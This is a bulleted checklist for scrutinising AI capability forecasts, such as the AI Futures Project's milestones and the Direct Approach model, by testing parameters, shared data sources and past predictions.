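- Write down the exact event and conditions. An Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher are different milestones, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.
- Find the parameter with the least evidence behind it and vary it across its plausible range. In the Direct Approach that is the slowdown factor, which the best-known test of the model left unchanged.
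- See whether the tests include the option least favorable to the conclusion, such as constant doubling times in a forecast of rapid acceleration.
- Vary at least two uncertain inputs together. The required horizon looks harmless until doublings stop getting quicker.
- Trace each method to its data and to the person who chose its parameters. If several methods share either, remove them all at once and see what is left.
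- Compare the model's output with its authors' own forecast. Brendan Halstead's August model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% to allow for things the model left out.
- If the forecast has moved, ask what the old model gives with the new data. Without that result, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the world.
- Look for an earlier prediction that has already come due, and check what probability the model gave to what happened.
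- Check that the inputs in the text match those in the code.
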